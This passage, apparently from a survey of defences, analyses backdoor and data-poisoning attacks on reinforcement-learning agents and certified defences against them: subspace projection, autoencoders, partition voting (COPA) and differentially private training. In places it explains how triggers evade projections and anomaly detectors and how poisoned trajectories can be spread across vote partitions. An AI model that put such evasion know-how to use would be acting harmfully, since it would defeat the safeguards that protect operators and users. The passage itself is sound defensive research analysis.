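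One trigger in one game shows that the assumption can fail in practice, but we can infer little from it about how often the assumption fails, or about triggers that lie partly inside the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues did not measure how much of the missing tile's effect lay in each part of the space. The algorithm takes several days to run, so it is hard to test many triggers this way.

### Radio telemetry with the trigger confined

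Uddin and colleagues did make that measurement in their tests of ORAN-DEFEND. Mobile-network operators increasingly buy control programs from outside vendors. These programs schedule traffic and allocate radio resources at intervals of 10 milliseconds to a second. The controller in these tests observes 160 numbers, the last 20 readings of each of eight quantities such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength. It chooses between a nominal action and a harmful one that degrades service. The data come from 16,482 windows of recorded network telemetry.

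Uddin and colleagues adapted four attacks to this setting. TrojDRL and BadRL tamper with observations and rewards while the agent collects experience, and SleeperNets and Q-Incept tamper with the stored experience afterwards. BadRL, which Cui, Han and colleagues published in 2024, limits poisoning to selected states. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* explains that only some training states strongly influence how the policy changes, and that BadRL poisons only the highest-ranked of these. In Uddin and colleagues' version, those are the states where the best action's estimated value most exceeds that of the attacker's action.

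In the first experiment, the trigger in both training and testing was a perturbation that makes the network look degraded, minus its component in the safe subspace. Projection onto 20 directions then recovered 100% of the lost return for all four attacks. Removing that component made Pf zero, so the projection was guaranteed to eliminate the trigger. The experiment therefore tested only whether the policy still acts well when it sees 20 directions instead of 160.

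The task's reward is the change in service quality minus a fixed penalty for every harmful action. Under attack, the return was −0.16 with no penalty, −2.54 with a penalty of 0.06 and −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12. An episode has 50 steps, whose discount factors add up to 39.5, so taking the harmful action at every step adds up to a penalty of 39.5 × 0.12 = 4.74. Subtracting this from the no-penalty return of −0.16 gives −4.90, almost exactly the reported −4.91. Nearly all the measured damage therefore comes from the penalty rather than from any deterioration of the network.

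A policy that ignored its observations and always took the nominal action would avoid every penalty, so full recovery is weak evidence that the projection preserves the information a controller needs. This also makes it less surprising that eight clean samples were enough. Once the user subtracts their average, eight samples span at most seven directions, so they cannot provide 20 meaningful directions for the projection.

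### The same attacks with the trigger unconfined

In a second experiment, Uddin and colleagues used the whole perturbation, including its component in the safe subspace. They describe each trigger by its *energy fraction*,

η = ‖f − Pf‖ / ‖f‖

which is 1 if the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions and 0 if it lies entirely in the safe subspace. "Energy" normally refers to squared length, but this is a ratio of plain lengths, so it makes the removable part look larger. By Pythagoras, the projection leaves a fraction √(1 − η²) of the trigger's length.

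| Attack | Energy fraction η | The same fraction in squared lengths | Trigger length left after projection | Return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 97% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 45% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 20% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 13% | 93% | 0.0% |

The projection can fail completely on triggers that are partly outside the safe subspace. For TrojDRL, it removed 36% of the perturbation by this measure and recovered nothing. The part of a trigger that gets through can also be harmless. For BadRL, about a sixth of the trigger's length got through, and the policy still behaved normally.

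Uddin and colleagues go further and call the energy fraction the sole predictor of recovery, but four data points cannot establish this. The recoveries fall in the predicted order, but four unrelated values would do so by chance one time in 24, and the two lowest recoveries are nearly equal. Only SleeperNets lies between success and failure, and its measured recovery varies from 22.1% here to 7.5% in a separate comparison with the same projection. The data are therefore not enough to locate a threshold or determine how quickly recovery falls as more of the trigger survives the projection.

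The attacks also differ in their trained policies, and BadRL uses a sparse patch while the others change much more of the telemetry. BadRL was the weakest attack, with a return of about −2.2 compared with −4.6 to −4.8 for the others, so its backdoor may have been easier to deactivate. A cleaner test would use a single policy and a trigger of fixed length, and rotate the trigger gradually from the discarded directions into the safe subspace.

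The energy fraction η may also be insufficient to predict the outcome, because the policy responds to Pf itself, not to its share of the trigger. Doubling f doubles Pf but leaves η the same, so an attacker could compensate for a high η with a larger trigger. Predicting the outcome requires knowing the size of Pf and how sensitive the policy is in that direction.

### Calibration on contaminated data

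The user must fit the projection on clean observations, but may use live telemetry that contains the trigger. Suppose a fraction q of the calibration observations contain the same trigger f. This adds a variance of q(1−q)·‖f‖² along f, or 0.09·‖f‖² when q is 10%. If that is larger than the variance of the weakest direction kept, the procedure can include the trigger's direction in the safe subspace. Large triggers far from the safe subspace are the most likely to enter it through contaminated calibration data, even though they are the easiest to remove after clean calibration.

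When Uddin and colleagues tested 10% contamination with the unconfined triggers, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero. Recovery from SleeperNets and TrojDRL was already low, so it had little room to fall. Recovery from Q-Incept rose from zero to 33%, which they do not explain.

With confined triggers, recovery stayed at 100% even though the clean and contaminated subspaces were nearly perpendicular, with an average angle of about 79 degrees between them. Projecting onto the contaminated subspace would normally discard much of what the clean projection keeps. The policy probably takes the nominal action on almost any input without a strong trigger, in which case the full recovery is due more to the task than to tolerance to contamination.

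### A detector that fails with the projection

ORAN-DEFEND also raises an alarm when the projection changes an observation by an unusually large distance, measured as ‖s − Ps‖ for centred observations. Uddin and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of clean calibration samples exceed it. They evaluated how well this distance identifies triggers using AUROC, the probability that a random triggered observation scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance level. AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 on confined triggers, but only 0.52 to 0.62 on the three unconfined triggers that the projection failed to stop.

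Both failures occur because the score measures only what the projection removes, so it contains no information about Pf. For TrojDRL, triggered windows scored lower on average than clean ones, because the perturbation reduced the telemetry's variation outside the safe subspace. A user who gets no alarm therefore cannot conclude that the projection has worked.

A small neural network that used features such as ratios between measurements perfectly separated clean from triggered windows for all four attacks, so the observations still contained evidence of tampering. But training such a classifier requires labelled examples of both classes, and a user who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples.

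### An autoencoder instead of a projection

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Bharti and colleagues point out that their projection is a special case in which both steps are linear. A nonlinear autoencoder can also learn a curved or broken-up set of normal observations. In the traffic-signal example, it could learn to map every input, including (1, 1), to one of the three clean points, while still telling red, green and dark apart.

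Uddin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 24-number bottleneck on clean telemetry only, and gave its reconstruction to the policy. On the unconfined triggers, the autoencoder recovered all the lost return for TrojDRL and BadRL, 96.0% for Q-Incept and 94.7% for SleeperNets. Applying the projection to the reconstruction made almost no difference. The failure in the previous experiment was therefore due to the linear projection, not to a general limit on cleaning observations.

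But the autoencoder has no such proof. The proof for the projection uses P(s + f) = Ps + Pf to treat the trigger f separately from the observation s. With a nonlinear reconstruction g, the effect of f depends on s, and no simple condition on f ensures that g(s + f) = g(s). An attacker who knows or can guess g could look for a trigger that survives it, and Uddin and colleagues did not test such an attacker. The task is also easy enough that a reconstruction that merely pushed triggered windows towards the average would probably restore the nominal action.

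### The smoothness assumption

Uddin and colleagues state that Bharti and colleagues' guarantee holds for all four confined attacks. The attacks satisfy the trigger assumption because Uddin and colleagues designed the triggers to do so. But the theorem also requires an L-Lipschitz policy, and their controller is not L-Lipschitz.

The controller is a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates the long-run value of each action and takes the one with the higher estimate. Like any policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, it has no finite L, so the right-hand side of the theorem is infinite.

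A working backdoor must cause such an abrupt switch. Let h(s) be the estimated value of the harmful action minus that of the nominal one. It is negative at a clean observation and positive at a triggered one, so it must cross zero somewhere on the straight line between them, and the action flips there. Adding a small, fixed share of random actions shrinks the jump but does not remove it.

Choosing actions at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the estimated values, would solve this formally. For a softmax with temperature τ and two actions, L = M/(2τ) is enough if h changes by at most M per unit of distance. As τ shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the original DQN and L grows towards infinity, so a finite L requires the policy to act more randomly than the DQN.

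The result of the first experiment does not need this assumption. If P̂f = 0 for the projection in use, a greedy policy receives the same input with or without the trigger, so its return is also the same. The user can then measure that return directly in clean episodes. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that about 185 fresh clean episodes are enough to estimate the sanitized policy's value to within 10 points with 95% confidence. This is far fewer than the 860 million samples in the earlier calculation, but this approach assumes that the trigger lies exactly in the directions the user discards, which nobody can verify without knowing the trigger.

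### Triggers that are events

Bharti and colleagues' formula s + f describes a trigger that alters the victim's observation but not the true state s. Other triggers change the state itself. Gong and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a traffic-control system in which the attacker drives one of the vehicles and activates the backdoor by accelerating or braking. In the two-player contests of Wang and colleagues, the trigger is a sequence of legal moves by the opponent. In both cases the victim observes the state correctly, so f = 0.

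The subspace assumption holds trivially in these cases, but the theorem gives no protection. It compares performance in one fixed environment, where the backdoored policy is optimal in clean play. An opponent who changes tactics creates a different environment and can lead the agent into states that the clean episodes never contained. An accurate projection passes those states on to the policy, which may behave in any way there.

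In the game Pursuit, four agents must cooperate to surround a fleeing one. Ashcraft and Karra trained one of the four pursuers to stop just before completing the capture, so the trigger is a position one step away from success. Removing that position from the observation would remove the information the pursuer needs to complete the capture.

A trigger can also be a sequence of observations that each look ordinary. *Plan2Cleanse* notes that a defender then has to recognise a subtle pattern over many steps. The projection may still stop some sequence triggers. Yu and colleagues built one from a patch that moves through the four corners of the screen, and a projection that removes the patch from each frame would break the sequence. They did not report testing this, and they left the projection out of their multi-agent tests, describing it as a single-agent method.

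To defend against triggers that are sequences of genuine observations, a user could try combining more frames into one long observation and projecting that. Using twenty frames of Breakout instead of four would make D five times as large, and the eigenvector calculation would take about 125 times as much computation. This approach would also have the same problem as the traffic signal example, with moments in time in place of lamps. If an opponent sometimes moves and sometimes stands still at each moment of clean play, the safe subspace already contains the directions that describe standing still, so the projection keeps them however long the opponent stands there.

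## Voting among policies trained on separate parts of the data

A developer who trains a policy from recorded trajectories can limit each trajectory's influence on the result. COPA, a method from Wu and colleagues, does this by training many policies on separate parts of the data and having them vote on every action. An attacker who alters a few trajectories can corrupt only a few of these policies, too few to overturn a large majority.

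The idea comes from image classification. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits a training set into k parts, trains one classifier on each part and returns the label with the most votes. It assigns each image to a part using a *hash function*, a fixed rule that turns a record into a whole number. This one adds up the image's pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. The result depends only on the image itself, so an attacker cannot move an image to another part by adding, deleting or reordering other images.

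In one experiment, 60,000 images of handwritten digits were split into 1,200 parts of about 50 images each, and a classifier was trained on each part. A single classifier was right 77% of the time, while the vote was right 95.85% of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and would provably stay correct after any 448 additions to or removals from the training data. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), such a vote can also stop backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data.

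### One policy, one vote

COPA treats a whole trajectory as the record. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each trajectory and use it to assign the trajectory to one of u parts. For Atari games, the hash is the sum of all pixel values in all frames.
2. Train one policy on each part, with any offline algorithm that produces a choice among a fixed list of actions.
3. At each step of an episode, give the current observation to all u policies and count their votes.
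4. Take the action with the most votes, and break ties by a fixed order.

Adding or removing a trajectory changes one part and therefore one policy. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls that policy's vote at every observation. The other policies stay the same only if training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same policy. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the training data and fix the random seeds. They also compute the constants for rescaling pixel values separately for each part, because constants computed from the whole dataset would give every record a small influence on every policy.

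Suppose 50 policies cast 31, 12 and 7 votes for three actions. The leader's margin over the runner-up is 19, and each vote that the attacker moves from the leader to the runner-up reduces it by 2. After nine changes the count is 22 to 21 and the leader still wins. A tenth makes it 21 to 22. In general, the tolerable poisoning size is

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − e)/2⌋

where n₁ is the number of votes for the chosen action, n₂ is the number for its strongest rival, and e is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. In the example, K is 9 either way.

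Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the old and new versions may belong to different parts of the data, so one replacement can corrupt two policies. The vote in the example tolerates nine changes, and therefore four replacements. Five replacements can corrupt ten policies and overturn the vote.

An attacker who knows the hash can put each altered trajectory in a different part, because changing one pixel value by 1 moves a trajectory to another part. An attacker who is unlucky or doesn't know the hash might put many altered trajectories in the same few parts. The action would then stay the same after far more than nine changes, but this can't be guaranteed.

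Wu and colleagues prove that this certificate is *tight* because, for some learning algorithm, K + 1 changes are enough to change the action, so no larger number could be certified for every algorithm. The algorithm in their proof picks the memorised action with the highest recorded reward, so a single false record controls the policy. The certificate is conservative for algorithms used in practice, which average over thousands of trajectories and may need many false ones before their vote changes.

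The developer can only count votes from policies trained on the available data, which may already be poisoned, but the action certificate still holds. If poisoning made at most K changes, undoing it also takes at most K changes, so policies trained on the clean data would have chosen the same action. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) make this point in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* about the same voting scheme applied to language models. The developer can also compute K from the votes at each step of deployment, and could ask a person to check any action with a small margin.

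### Votes from several recent steps

At some moments in an episode, the policies disagree and a wrong action does serious harm. In Breakout, this happens as the ball approaches the paddle. An attacker who can change the action only at these moments may ruin the whole episode, even if the votes are nearly unanimous at all other steps. Wu and colleagues try to protect these *bottleneck states* by also counting votes from the steps just before them.

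In their example, six policies choose between actions A and B. At the current step the vote is 3 to 3, and the tie goes to A. One changed vote would give B the win, so the tolerable size is 0. Counting votes over the last seven steps instead gives A 36 and B 6. Corrupting a policy that voted for A all seven times can switch seven votes to B, which cuts A's lead of 30 by 14. Corrupting two such policies leaves A ahead by 2, and corrupting a third would reverse the result, so the tolerable size rises to 2.

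The exact calculation takes into account that some policies are less useful to the attacker than others. If the window has W steps, corrupting policy i narrows the margin between the chosen action a and a rival b by at most

hᵢ = (i's votes for a) + W − (i's votes for b)

The developer sorts these numbers from largest to smallest and counts how many can be subtracted from the margin, in that order, without letting the rival win. The developer repeats this for every rival and takes the lowest count. Assuming that every policy could narrow the margin by 2W would be simpler but would give weaker certificates. For example, if three policies each voted four times for a and once for b, the margin is 9 and each policy can narrow it by 8, so a still wins if one policy is corrupted. Under the simpler rule, one policy could narrow the margin by 10, so the certificate would not cover even one corrupted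 policy.

Choosing W in advance requires some knowledge of the task, so another version chooses the window at each step, up to a maximum length, that gives the largest average margin per step. The attacker can then influence the choice of window as well as the votes. In the six-policy example with a maximum of eight steps, the rule chooses all eight, over which A leads by an average of 4.5 votes. Suppose the attacker makes two policies vote for B throughout. A still leads over eight steps, but by an average of only 0.5, while B now leads by 5 to 1 at the current step. The rule switches to the one-step window and selects B. The tolerable size is therefore 1, although a fixed window of eight steps would tolerate 2.

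Wu and colleagues tested all three votes on Breakout; Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road; and Highway, a driving simulator. The table shows their results with the data split into 50 parts and a policy trained on each with the DQN algorithm. The returns are averages over 20 episodes, each lasting up to 1,000 steps in the Atari games and up to 30 steps in Highway.

| Task and measure | One policy, all data | Single-step vote | Fixed window of 4 | Chosen window, up to 5 |
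|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, clean return | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Freeway, average tolerable size | – | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
| Breakout, clean return | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Breakout, average tolerable size | – | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Highway, clean return | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |
| Highway, average tolerable size | – | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |

Windows help a little in Freeway, where the right action at one step is usually right at the next. In the other two tasks the agent has to change direction often, and old votes hinder those changes. With the single-step vote, the Highway agent changed its action at 55.5% of steps. A window of four reduced this to about 26%, and the return fell by more than half.

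A certificate can improve while the policy gets much worse. With 30 parts in Breakout, the window of four raised the average tolerable size from 1.08 to 1.28 but cut the average score from 58.65 to 13.50. An agent that plays badly in a very stable way, like the driving policy that always brakes, does well on tolerable size.

Freeway's large margins may have a similar explanation. The right action there is nearly always to move forward, so 50 policies can easily agree on it. The average margin is a poor measure of agreement in the rare moments when the agent has to stop for a car, which are also the moments an attacker would target.

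Wu and colleagues also trained policies with QR-DQN and C51, two algorithms that estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. They report that both consistently produce more robust votes than DQN, but their averages only partly support this. With the single-step vote and 50 parts, C51 had the highest averages in Breakout (2.43) and Highway (7.95). However, QR-DQN's 6.52 in Highway was below DQN's 7.16, and in Freeway the three were practically equal.

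### A lower bound on the return

An attacker who can change a single action can send the agent into states it would not otherwise have visited, and action certificates from the original episode do not cover those states. A reward certificate therefore has to follow every path the attacker could cause. This requires knowing which actions are possible at each state under a given budget.

For the single-step vote, action a is possible under budget K if

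Σ max(n_b − n_a − K + e_b, 0) ≤ K

where the sum runs over the rival actions b, and e_b is 1 if a tie between a and b would go to b. The attacker can raise a to at most n_a + K votes. The left side counts the votes that the attacker must take away from the rivals so that a wins with that total, and there are only K votes to take. In the earlier example with 31, 12 and 7 votes, and with ties going to the action listed first, the second action becomes possible at K = 10 and the third at K = 13. If only the third would be dangerous, the vote tolerates 12 changes rather than 9.

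Ghitu and Wicker do a calculation of this kind for language models and describe it as the first certificate against targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one specific output. Wu and colleagues' action set had already provided the same information for policies.

Comparing each action only with the leader would make the set of possible actions too large. With votes of 10, 9 and 1 and a budget of 5, the set would include the third action, because moving five votes to it from the leader puts it ahead by 6 to 5. The third action still could not win, because the second would keep its 9 votes.

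A tree search computes the reward certificate. It starts at K = 0, where there is only one path, and records that path's return. It then raises K to the next value at which some state on an explored path gains a possible action, follows the new branches to their ends and records the lowest return found so far, which is the certified lower bound for this K. When rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its accumulated reward reaches the current minimum, because the branch can no longer lower that minimum.

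The search requires a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so that each branch has a single next state. It also needs a finite list of actions, which excludes robots that choose a continuous torque or steering angle. Wu and colleagues suggest handling random environments by repeating each action many times to find its likely results, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that COPA certifies individual trajectories rather than a policy's overall performance. They use noise during training to avoid these restrictions.

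How close the certificates come to the best possible ones depends on the vote:

| Vote, with its name in COPA | Action certificate | Set of possible actions, for the reward certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step (PARL) | Tight | Tight |
| Fixed window (TPARL) | Tight | Valid but may be too large; finding the smallest valid set is NP-complete |
| Chosen window (DPARL) | Valid; a tight version is an open problem | Valid; a tight version is an open problem |

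With a fixed window, the attacker has to find a few policies whose corruption makes the desired action outvote every rival at once, and each policy may weaken different rivals. This is as hard as *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Set cover is *NP-complete*, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in every case. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the attacker choose the best K policies separately for each rival. The resulting set of possible actions may include some that no attack can cause, which makes the bound lower than necessary but still valid.

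They take the hardness result as a sign that the fixed window is robust, since the best targeted attack is hard to compute. This is weak protection, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and an attack can succeed without being the best one.

Even for the single-step vote, "tight" applies to the set of actions at one state, not to the return of a whole episode. The search lets the attacker choose a different set of K policies to corrupt at each state, but a real attacker poisons the data once and corrupts the same policies throughout. Suppose three policies vote at three states along a path, and the safe action gets votes from policies 1 and 2 at the first state, 1 and 3 at the second, and 2 and 3 at the third. With K = 1, the search includes a path on which all three votes go wrong, although corrupting any one policy can reverse only two of them.

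The number of paths is the main practical limit. If two actions are possible at each of 30 steps in an episode, there can be about a billion paths. Wu and colleagues therefore certified returns only over the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout, although Atari episodes can last tens of thousands of steps. Their action certificates cover up to 1,000 steps in the Atari games. Highway episodes have 30 steps, so the return certificate covers the whole episode.

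In Kiourti and colleagues' experiments, hits of the ball in Breakout were 20 to 26 steps apart, so 75 steps allow about three hits. With the single-step vote and no poisoning, the agent earned 2 points in that time, so an integer lower bound on its return can only be 2, 1 or 0. The corresponding return was 4 in Freeway and 28.31 in Highway. As with actions, the certified return withstood larger poisoning budgets in Freeway than in the other two tasks, and voting over windows of recent steps improved it only in Freeway.

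The reward certificate is also useful to fewer people than the action certificate. The search has to replay an episode up to any step and try a different action, so the developer needs a simulator, which users of recorded data often lack. A developer with a simulator and suspect data has little need for the bound, because one clean run in a deterministic environment gives the exact return of the policy they already have. The bound is more useful before an attack, when someone with trusted data can find out how much damage later tampering could do to a retrained policy. Researchers can also use it to compare training methods.

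### The cost of splitting the data

Each policy learns from a fraction of the records. For the single-step vote with 50 parts, this lowered the return by about 9% in Freeway and made no measurable difference in Highway. The return fell by 38% in Breakout, but the single policy's scores varied so widely (a spread of 117 around an average of 97.6) that 20 games are too few to establish the true size of the loss. Scores were much lower with a window of four, and that drop is too large to attribute to chance.

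The performance loss is probably this small because the datasets were so large. Freeway has 121,892 trajectories and Breakout has 209,049, which leaves about 2,400 and 4,200 for each of 50 policies. Wu and colleagues show the training curves of five DQN policies for each task. In Freeway, most learned more slowly than a policy trained on all the data, and a few failed to learn at all. A failed policy still votes, so it can reduce the margin even without an attack.

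More parts allow larger certificates, because even a unanimous vote of u policies cannot tolerate more than u/2 changes. Going from 30 to 50 parts raised the average tolerable size for DQN's single-step vote from 9.90 to 16.78 in Freeway and from 1.08 to 2.07 in Breakout. But this stops working when the parts become too small to learn from. Levine and Feizi found this with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes:

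| Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None, since the vote is wrong for over half |

Splitting the data also adds more training work for policies than for classifiers. Levine and Feizi's classifiers trained faster on smaller parts, so the total work did not grow by a factor of k. In COPA's Atari experiments, every policy trained for 50 rounds of a million sampled transitions, regardless of the size of its part. Fifty policies therefore took 50 times as much training as one, though they can train in parallel.

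Voting also requires more computation after training, because every policy has to process every observation. With a single policy, a 1,000-step episode took 2.5 seconds in Freeway and 2 seconds in Breakout. With 50 policies and a chosen window, it took 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 in Breakout, or roughly a tenth of a second per action. Ghitu and Wicker face the same problem with language models and call the delay an open challenge. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes voting faster but weakens the guarantees.

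### Budgets compared with attacks

The largest tolerable poisoning size at any step was about 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout. The averages for DQN's single-step vote are lower, at about 0.014% in Freeway and 0.001% in Breakout. The Breakout average corresponds to replacing one trajectory out of 209,049.

Wu and colleagues point out that certificates for classifiers are also small on hard tasks, such as 20 changes among 39,209 images of traffic signs. But these percentages depend heavily on the number of parts. With 50 parts the limit is 25 changes, whether the dataset has a thousand trajectories or a million, so a larger dataset makes the percentage smaller. The 0.008% that Liu and colleagues quote for COPA when comparing it with their own method also depends on the number of parts. Levine and Feizi could reach 448 changes among 60,000 digits, or 0.75%, because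 50 images per part were enough for a useful vote.

Splitting the data into more parts would still leave the budget far below the size of the attacks on offline training that Gong and colleagues tested, which altered 10% of the data. In a dataset the size of Freeway's, 10% is about 12,200 trajectories, or 24,400 changes if every altered trajectory moves to another part. To tolerate that many changes, a unanimous vote would need at least 48,800 policies, each trained on two or three trajectories.

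A better way of combining the votes may not help much either. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to predict accurately, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each voter uses the most data-efficient learner. The conjecture is unproven and concerns classification, but it suggests that tolerating more poisoning will mainly require policies that learn from fewer trajectories. Improvements within the constant factor are still possible, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates for classifiers by using each sample to train several voters in a planned pattern.

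Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee blindly when an attacker can change many training trajectories or modify the training algorithm. For example, if a developer trained all 50 policies with a compromised software library like the one Vyas, Caron and colleagues studied, every policy could inherit the same backdoor. The policies would then all vote for the attacker's action, and the formula for K would return its maximum value, 25.

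## Training with noise so that no few records matter

COPA confines each false trajectory to a single policy. Liu and colleagues instead let every policy learn from the whole dataset, but add enough random noise to training that a few records can barely change the outcome. They build on *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006 to publish results from sensitive data without exposing anyone's record.

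### From privacy to poisoning

Suppose a hospital trains a treatment policy on patient records. The training procedure M is random, so running it twice on the same data gives two different policies. M is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible policies,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can stand for any property of a policy, such as prescribing a certain drug to a certain kind of patient. If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, and 5% of the policies trained on D′ have the property, then at most 5.05% of those trained on D have it. Someone who inspects the finished policy therefore learns almost nothing about whether a particular patient was in the data.

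The inequality holds no matter why the datasets differ in one record, so an attacker who falsifies one record cannot make any outcome much more likely. Ma, Zhu and Hsu studied this use of privacy in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), well before anyone applied it to offline reinforcement learning.

For several false records, we can chain the inequality. Let D₀, D₁ and D₂ each differ from the next in one record. Then

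Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

After r changes, ε has grown to rε and δ has grown to

δ_r = δ · (e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 for one record, changing 70 records gives a total ε of 0.7 and a total δ of about 0.001. The attacker can then roughly double the probability of an outcome. Changing 700 records gives a total ε of 7 and a total δ above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the attacker.

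*Rényi differential privacy* is a variant that limits a weighted average of the ratio between the two probabilities, where a number α > 1 sets how heavily large ratios count. It gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss over many training steps, so it usually gives stronger certificates for neural networks.

### Clipped and noisy updates

A neural network learns through many small updates to its weights. For each batch of data, the training algorithm computes a *gradient*, the direction to move the weights to reduce the error. Without a limit, one extreme record could produce a huge gradient and dominate an update. Liu and colleagues prevent this in one of two ways, depending on whether they count false transitions or false trajectories.

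When they count transitions, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, in which every transition has the same small probability q of being included.
2. Compute the gradients and shorten any that is longer than a limit C.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every component, and update the weights.

The *noise multiplier* σ is the ratio of the noise to the largest push that one transition can give. At σ = 2, the noise in each weight is twice that push. Training still works because thousands of clean records push in similar directions over many steps, while the noise mostly cancels out. A single transition also has few chances to affect training, since with 2 million transitions and batches of 32, its chance of entering a given batch is 0.0016%.

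The limit has to apply to each transition's gradient separately. The pseudocode of Liu and colleagues shortens the gradient of the whole batch, which would let one false transition change the update by up to 2C. The pseudocode is probably a simplification, because their description mentions gradients for each sample and Opacus, the privacy library they used, computes them.

A false trajectory can contain thousands of false transitions, so limiting the effect of each transition is not enough. To defend against these attacks, Liu and colleagues adapted DP-FedAvg, which Google researchers designed for learning from many people's devices without revealing any one person's data. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random set of trajectories and trains a separate copy of the current policy on each one. It limits the total change in each copy's weights to C, however many of the trajectory's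 transitions are false. It then averages the changes, adds noise and updates the shared policy.

The two counts correspond to different attackers. Someone who interferes during data collection can change the rest of an episode by altering one step, so the natural unit is the whole trajectory. Someone who edits the records after collection changes only the transitions they edit.

The noise makes training random, so the certificates apply to the distribution of policies that training can produce. Liu and colleagues sample this distribution by training 50 policies with different noise. They play ten episodes with each, 500 in total, and allow a failure probability of 0.001 for their estimates.

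### A lower bound on the average return

Let the return X lie between 0 and b, and let J be its average over both the randomness of training and the randomness of the environment. This average equals

J = ∫₀ᵇ Pr[X > t] dt

Playing an episode doesn't use the training data, so it cannot reveal anything about the data that the policy doesn't already contain. The privacy inequality therefore still holds for the return. For every threshold t,

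Pr[X_clean > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X_poisoned > t] + δ

where ε and δ are now the totals for r changes. Integrating both sides from 0 to b gives J_clean ≤ e^ε · J_poisoned + bδ, and rearranging gives the certificate:

J_poisoned ≥ e^(−ε) · (J_clean − bδ)

Suppose clean training gives an average return of 16 out of a possible 20, with ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.001. The poisoned policies then have an average return of at least (16 − 0.02)/2 = 7.99. In the earlier example with ε = 0.01 per record, a total of ε = ln 2 corresponds to about 70 changes. With 140 changes, the bound falls to about 3.9.

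The Rényi version, after some rearranging, is

J_poisoned ≥ e^(−ε) · J_clean · (J_clean/b)^(1/(α−1))

which gives 7.80 for the same numbers and α = 10. It has no term to subtract, so it never reaches zero, although it can become too small to be useful.

The privacy inequality also limits how much the shortfall, b − J, can grow, which gives better bounds when the clean return is close to its maximum. In the example, the clean shortfall is 4, so the poisoned shortfall is at most 2 × 4 + 0.02 = 8.02. This guarantees a return of at least 11.98 instead of 7.99. Liu and colleagues do not use the shortfall bound.

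The developer also has to estimate J from a limited number of episodes. With 500 independent episodes and a failure probability of 0.001, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a safety margin of 8.7% of b. That lowers the estimate in the example from 16 to 14.26, and the certificate from 7.99 to 7.12. (The formula that Liu and colleagues print has a sign error and would add this margin instead of subtracting it.)

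The 500 episodes are not independent, however, because ten come from each policy, and a badly trained policy will tend to do badly in all ten. A cautious developer could average each policy's ten episodes and treat the 50 averages as independent samples. The margin would then be 27.6% of b, and the certificate would fall to 5.23. This margin is too pessimistic if the 50 policies perform almost equally well, but Liu and colleagues do not report how much the policies' returns vary.

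The guarantee applies to the average policy, so a developer who deploys one of the 50 could still get a bad one. The original privacy inequality implies that, with the same ε and δ, if 1% of cleanly trained policies fall below some safe return, at most 2.1% of poisoned ones do. Verifying the 1% figure would require training far more than 50 clean policies.

### Certifying an action through its vote share

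Training with noise can produce many different policies, and for a given observation, some share of them would choose each action. Liu and colleagues estimate these shares from the votes of their 50 policies and take the action with the largest share. The privacy inequality limits how much poisoning can change each share, so poisoning cannot change the chosen action if its lowest possible share exceeds the highest possible share of every other action.

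Suppose one action has a true share of 90% and its only rival has 10%. Ignoring δ, poisoning can reduce the first to 0.9·e^(−ε) and raise the second to 0.1·e^ε. The first action stays ahead as long as e^(2ε) is below 9, which means ε must be below about 1.1.

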